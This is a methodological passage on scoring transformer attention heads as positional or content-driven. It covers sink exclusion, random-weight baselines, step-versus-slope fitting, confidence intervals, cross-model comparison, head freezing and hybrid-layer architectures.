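3. Calculate the two deviations from the exclusion theorem, $D_{\text{pos}}$ and $D_{\text{sym}}$, and combine them into a content score:

$$c = \frac{D_{\text{pos}}}{D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}}$$

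4. Repeat this for many query tokens and prompts, and keep the individual scores as well as each head's average.

A purely positional head scores 0, a purely content-driven head scores 1, and a head with equal deviations scores 0.5. If both deviations are close to zero, the exclusion theorem implies that attention is nearly uniform. The ratio then mostly reflects noise, so these heads belong in a separate group. The logits of tokens that receive almost no attention count as much as any others, so the calculation is worth repeating with attention weights.

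This method doesn't work for GPT-2 or for NoPE layers. Their logit formulas have no separate position term, so every head would score 1. In these cases, the researcher has to swap the text and run the whole model again. Running both tests is also useful in a RoPE model. If late heads look content-driven only in the text-swap test, they may be attending to locations that earlier heads found by content.

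The next step is to repeat the scoring without attention sinks. The researcher should look for sinks in every layer, because tokens other than the first can become them too. One possible rule is to exclude any token that receives over 0.3 of later tokens' attention on average, whatever the text, and rescale the remaining weights. Heads with less than a tenth of their attention left after this exclusion should form another group.

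Sinks could affect many heads. When Hassid and colleagues averaged each head's attention in RoBERTa, about 40% of the average patterns had most of their weight on the start marker or the separators.

Another option is to weight attention by the length of the transformed value vectors, as Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello do in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026). This reduces the influence of sinks without needing a rule to identify them.

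### Why layer averages mislead

Suppose every head in a model has a content score of either 0.1 or 0.9. An early layer has three content-driven heads out of 12, so its average is (3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 12 = 0.30. A later layer has eight, so its average is (8 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 12 = 0.63. The average rises because the later layer has more content-driven heads, but the rise could be mistaken for a gradual increase in how strongly each head responds to content.

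The averages would be the same if all 12 heads scored 0.30 in the early layer and 0.63 in the later one.

| | Average score | Heads above 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of head, early layer | 0.30 | 3 of 12 | 0.35 |
| Two kinds of head, later layer | 0.63 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| Identical heads, early layer | 0.30 | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| Identical heads, later layer | 0.63 | 12 of 12 | 0 |

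In one model, the mix of specialised heads changes with depth, while in the other all the heads change together. Layer averages can't distinguish these cases, and a cut-off of 0.5 on its own makes the second model's gradual change look like a complete switch. A plot with one point for each head in each layer would show the difference.

A single head's average score can also hide variation between prompts. A head that averages 0.5 may score about 0.5 on every prompt, or 0.1 on half of them and 0.9 on the rest. The individual scores from step 4 distinguish a head that always mixes position and content from one that changes with the prompt.

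### Untrained copies and scrambled text

A method can find apparently meaningful patterns in a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. In a similar example from the paper, a simple probe could to some extent predict the sentiment of film reviews from the hidden states of a BERT model with random weights.

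To check whether the increase in content-driven heads comes from training, the researcher can create copies of the model with the same architecture but new random weights, and score their heads on the same prompts. If the increase is larger in the trained model than in all 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With fewer than 20 copies, the p-value can't be below 0.05.

However, Li (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that untrained models predict some tokens with probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, and that biases from the random starting weights persist through training. Some structure in the untrained copies is therefore normal, and only the difference between them and the trained model is evidence of learning.

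It also helps to randomise the query and key weights of one layer at a time and leave the layers below it trained. If the layer's scores hardly change, they probably reflect the hidden states it receives more than what its own heads have learned.

Scrambled text tests whether content-driven heads need meaningful sentences. The table shows what to expect from the four imaginary heads in the "cat" example.

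| Head | When key vectors trade places | When the words are in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attention stays in place | Still attends one token back |
| Full-stop head | Attention follows the full stop | Still finds a full stop |
| Duplicate-token head | Attention follows the matching word | Still finds an earlier copy |
| Pronoun head | Attention follows the noun | Probably attends less to the right noun |

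Moving the keys separates the previous-token head from the others, while scrambling the text mainly affects the pronoun head. If late heads attend to the same words in scrambled text as in normal text, they are probably matching tokens rather than using the sentence's meaning. Full-stop heads look content-driven in both tests, so the researcher should report the trend twice, counting attention to punctuation once as content and once as structure.

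### Telling a step from a slope

A step model fits the scores with one level before a break and another after it, while a slope model fits them with a straight line. Any rising profile has a best-fitting step, so finding a break doesn't show that the model switches there.

The table gives the number of content-driven heads, out of 12 per layer, in two imaginary models with eight layers.

| Model | Content-driven heads in layers 1 to 8 | Squared error of best step | Squared error of best line |
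|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 3, 4, 8, 9, 8, 9 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

Both models average 3.5 content-driven heads per layer in the first half and 8.5 in the second, and the best-fitting step breaks between layers 4 and 5 in both. Only the fitting errors show that model A switches and model B changes steadily.

With real data, the researcher should fit both the step and the line to the individual head scores on half the prompts, then compare their errors on the other half. The step has three adjustable numbers (two levels and the position of the break) and the line has only two, so the step has more freedom to fit noise. Because the same heads appear in both halves, an unusual layer will look unusual in both. The researcher should therefore also leave out whole layers and predict their scores from the rest.

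If neither shape predicts well, the researcher should report that rather than choose the better one. Some models may return to positional attention near the output, and a curve that rises and then falls would describe them better.

An S-shaped curve avoids a strict choice between a step and a line:

$$f(\ell) = a + \frac{b-a}{1+e^{-k(\ell-L^*)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two levels, $L^*$ is the middle of the change and $k$ is its steepness. The curve goes from 10% to 90% of the rise over about $4.4/k$ layers, which is one layer for $k = 4.4$ and eight for $k = 0.55$.

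### An interval for the break

The best estimate of $L^*$ needs an interval, which will be too narrow if the calculation treats heads as independent. Heads in the same layer read the same hidden states, and in many current models several heads share one set of keys. If the scores of $n$ heads in a layer have a correlation of $r$ with each other, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

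independent heads. With 12 heads and a correlation of 0.2, that is 12 / 3.2 = 3.75. A model with 144 heads in 12 layers would then provide the information of about 45.

One solution is to add a shared layer effect $u_\ell$ to the curve, so that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ has the score

$$c_{\ell h} = f(\ell) + u_\ell + e_{\ell h}$$

where $e_{\ell h}$ is the head's own deviation. The researcher simulates many sets of scores from the fitted model, with new layer effects and head deviations each time, and finds the break in each. The range that contains the middle 95% of these breaks is the interval. An interval from layer 9 to layer 11 in a 32-layer model locates a change, but one from layer 4 to layer 25 doesn't. If scores cluster near 0.1 and 0.9, it is better to model the probability that a head is content-driven than to assume a bell-shaped spread.

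*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses a simpler test to compare the depths of heads with different roles in multi-step questions. The 14 heads that mainly affected an intermediate fact had a median layer of 23, and the 9 that mainly affected the final answer had a median layer of 31. Shuffling the role labels among the heads gave a p-value of 0.016 for the difference.

The paper describes this as a shift in depth rather than a clean separation. That is reasonable, because the medians could differ whether the change across layers is abrupt or gradual. Shuffling labels freely treats heads in the same layer as independent, so the true p-value may be higher.

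### Generalising beyond one model

A claim about transformers in general requires testing more models, because testing more heads from the same model only makes the result for that model more precise. For example, Maiorca and colleagues measured each head's share of its model's total attention in 67 open models, weighted by the length of the vector the head writes. They averaged these shares in ten bands of depth to get a profile for each model. Profiles from two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99 within a model, but the correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37.

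These profiles don't distinguish position from content, but they suggest that heads in one model don't represent heads in other models well. Maiorca and colleagues also found that models were most similar to versions trained from them, so results from a base model and its instruction-tuned version should not count as independent.

A simple analysis is to count how many unrelated models have more content-driven heads in their deeper half than in their shallower half. If an increase and a decrease were equally likely, the probability of an increase in at least nine of ten models would be 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Testing several training runs of one architecture, such as the ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed, would also help show how much the profile varies by chance.

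### Freezing heads and predicting the loss

Scores describe what heads do. Freezing each head's attention at its average tests whether the model needs that attention to change with the text. The researcher should calculate the averages on a separate set of texts and measure the increase in prediction error without training the model further. Freezing is a better test than removing heads because removal also disables the positional ones. Li and colleagues got lower perplexity when they trained models with frozen heads than when they removed the same heads.

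The content scores can be used to predict how much freezing a set of heads will raise the loss. In the layer with three heads at 0.9 and nine at 0.1, the scores add up to 3.6. If freezing all 12 heads raises the loss by 0.12, and each head's contribution is proportional to its score, freezing the three content-driven heads should raise the loss by 0.12 × 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.09. Freezing three positional heads should raise it by only 0.01, and freezing three heads chosen at random should raise it by 0.03 on average.

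The comparison should stay within a layer, because errors in early layers pass through all the later ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes a control of this kind that removes random heads from a chosen layer. Repeating the three-way comparison in several layers from each quarter of the model would show whether the scores predict the loss equally well at every depth.

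A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because the model may not need a content-driven head for the task or may have a backup for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such redundancy as a general problem for tests that remove parts of a model.

Freezing increasingly large groups can reveal such backups. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on two types of head, replacing the whole output of each selected head with an average. It did this in steps from 1% to 20% of all heads and measured the loss on 10,000 documents. Before ranking heads of one type, it excluded the top 2% of the other type so that heads with both roles didn't confound the comparison. Replacing the whole output also removes the information in the value vectors, which freezing only the attention weights would preserve.

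Averaging a head's attention over two sets of texts, one with punctuation always in the same places and one with it in different places, can help to separate position from structure. For a head that attends to full stops, the first average still points to the full stops, but the second is blurred, so freezing the head's attention to it stops the head from picking them out. A head that is harmless to freeze only with the fixed layout therefore probably follows structure.

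### Models with more than one type of layer

Many recent models are built with more than one type of layer, so a curve across all their layers partly reflects that design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 model releases with documented designs. None of the six from 2022–2023 combined different types of attention or memory, but nine of the 25 from 2024–2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to September).

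| Model | Year | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Full attention throughout |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Five local layers for each global layer |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2025 | Three RoPE layers limited to chunks of text for each NoPE layer with full attention |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | Full attention throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Four or five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer |
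| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 60 sliding-window layers and 10 global layers |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | 2026 | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Three linear-attention layers for each layer of multi-head latent attention |

Qwen3 and K2-Horizon are the simplest of these to test because all their layers are of one type. In the others, the mix of layer types can create an apparent trend with depth even if each type stays the same at every depth. Suppose a 12-layer model has full attention in layers 4, 8 and 12 and sliding windows elsewhere, and content-driven heads make up 75% of every full-attention layer and 25% of every sliding-window layer. The first six layers include one full-attention layer and average 33% content-driven heads, while the last six include two and average 42%.

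Rahimi and colleagues found that the influence of the first positions rose and fell across the early layers of GPT-Neo, whose layers alternate between local and global attention. They suggest that this alternation is the cause, and they warn that their method needs adapting for models with sliding windows.

The remedy is to fit a separate curve for each type of layer. In a model with sliding windows, the swapped blocks should also be close enough to the query for every layer to attend to them. Otherwise, a window layer can't respond to the swap, whatever its heads have learned.

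Llama 4 needs more care because its layer types differ in both range and position encoding. Moving key vectors would, by definition, give every head in its NoPE layers a content score of 1, so one layer in four would look fully content-driven. The only fair way to compare the two layer types is to swap the text and run the model again, although they would still differ in range.

Linear-attention layers have no softmax weights to score. They compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of keeping a separate key for every token. Some related designs still allow a rough equivalent. In Mamba-2, which Nemotron Nano 2 (2025) combines with full attention, the weight of token $i$ at position $t$ is

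$$m_{ti} = (r_t \cdot w_i) \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} g_j$$

Here $r_t$ is a vector for reading from the state, $w_i$ is a vector for writing to it, and each $g_j$ is a decay factor. The dot product depends on how well the two tokens match, while the product of decay factors usually shrinks with distance, at a rate that depends on the tokens in between. These weights can be negative and don't sum to one, so scores computed from them don't belong on the same curve as scores from ordinary attention heads.

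Tan and colleagues note that GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 select a limited set of tokens for attention in one layer and reuse that selection in later layers. Layers that share a selection provide less independent evidence of a trend, so the analysis should include a shared effect for each such group, as it does for heads within a layer.

Separating the layer types also leaves fewer layers for each curve. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only every fourth layer, so even a perfectly sharp switch could be located only to within about four layers.
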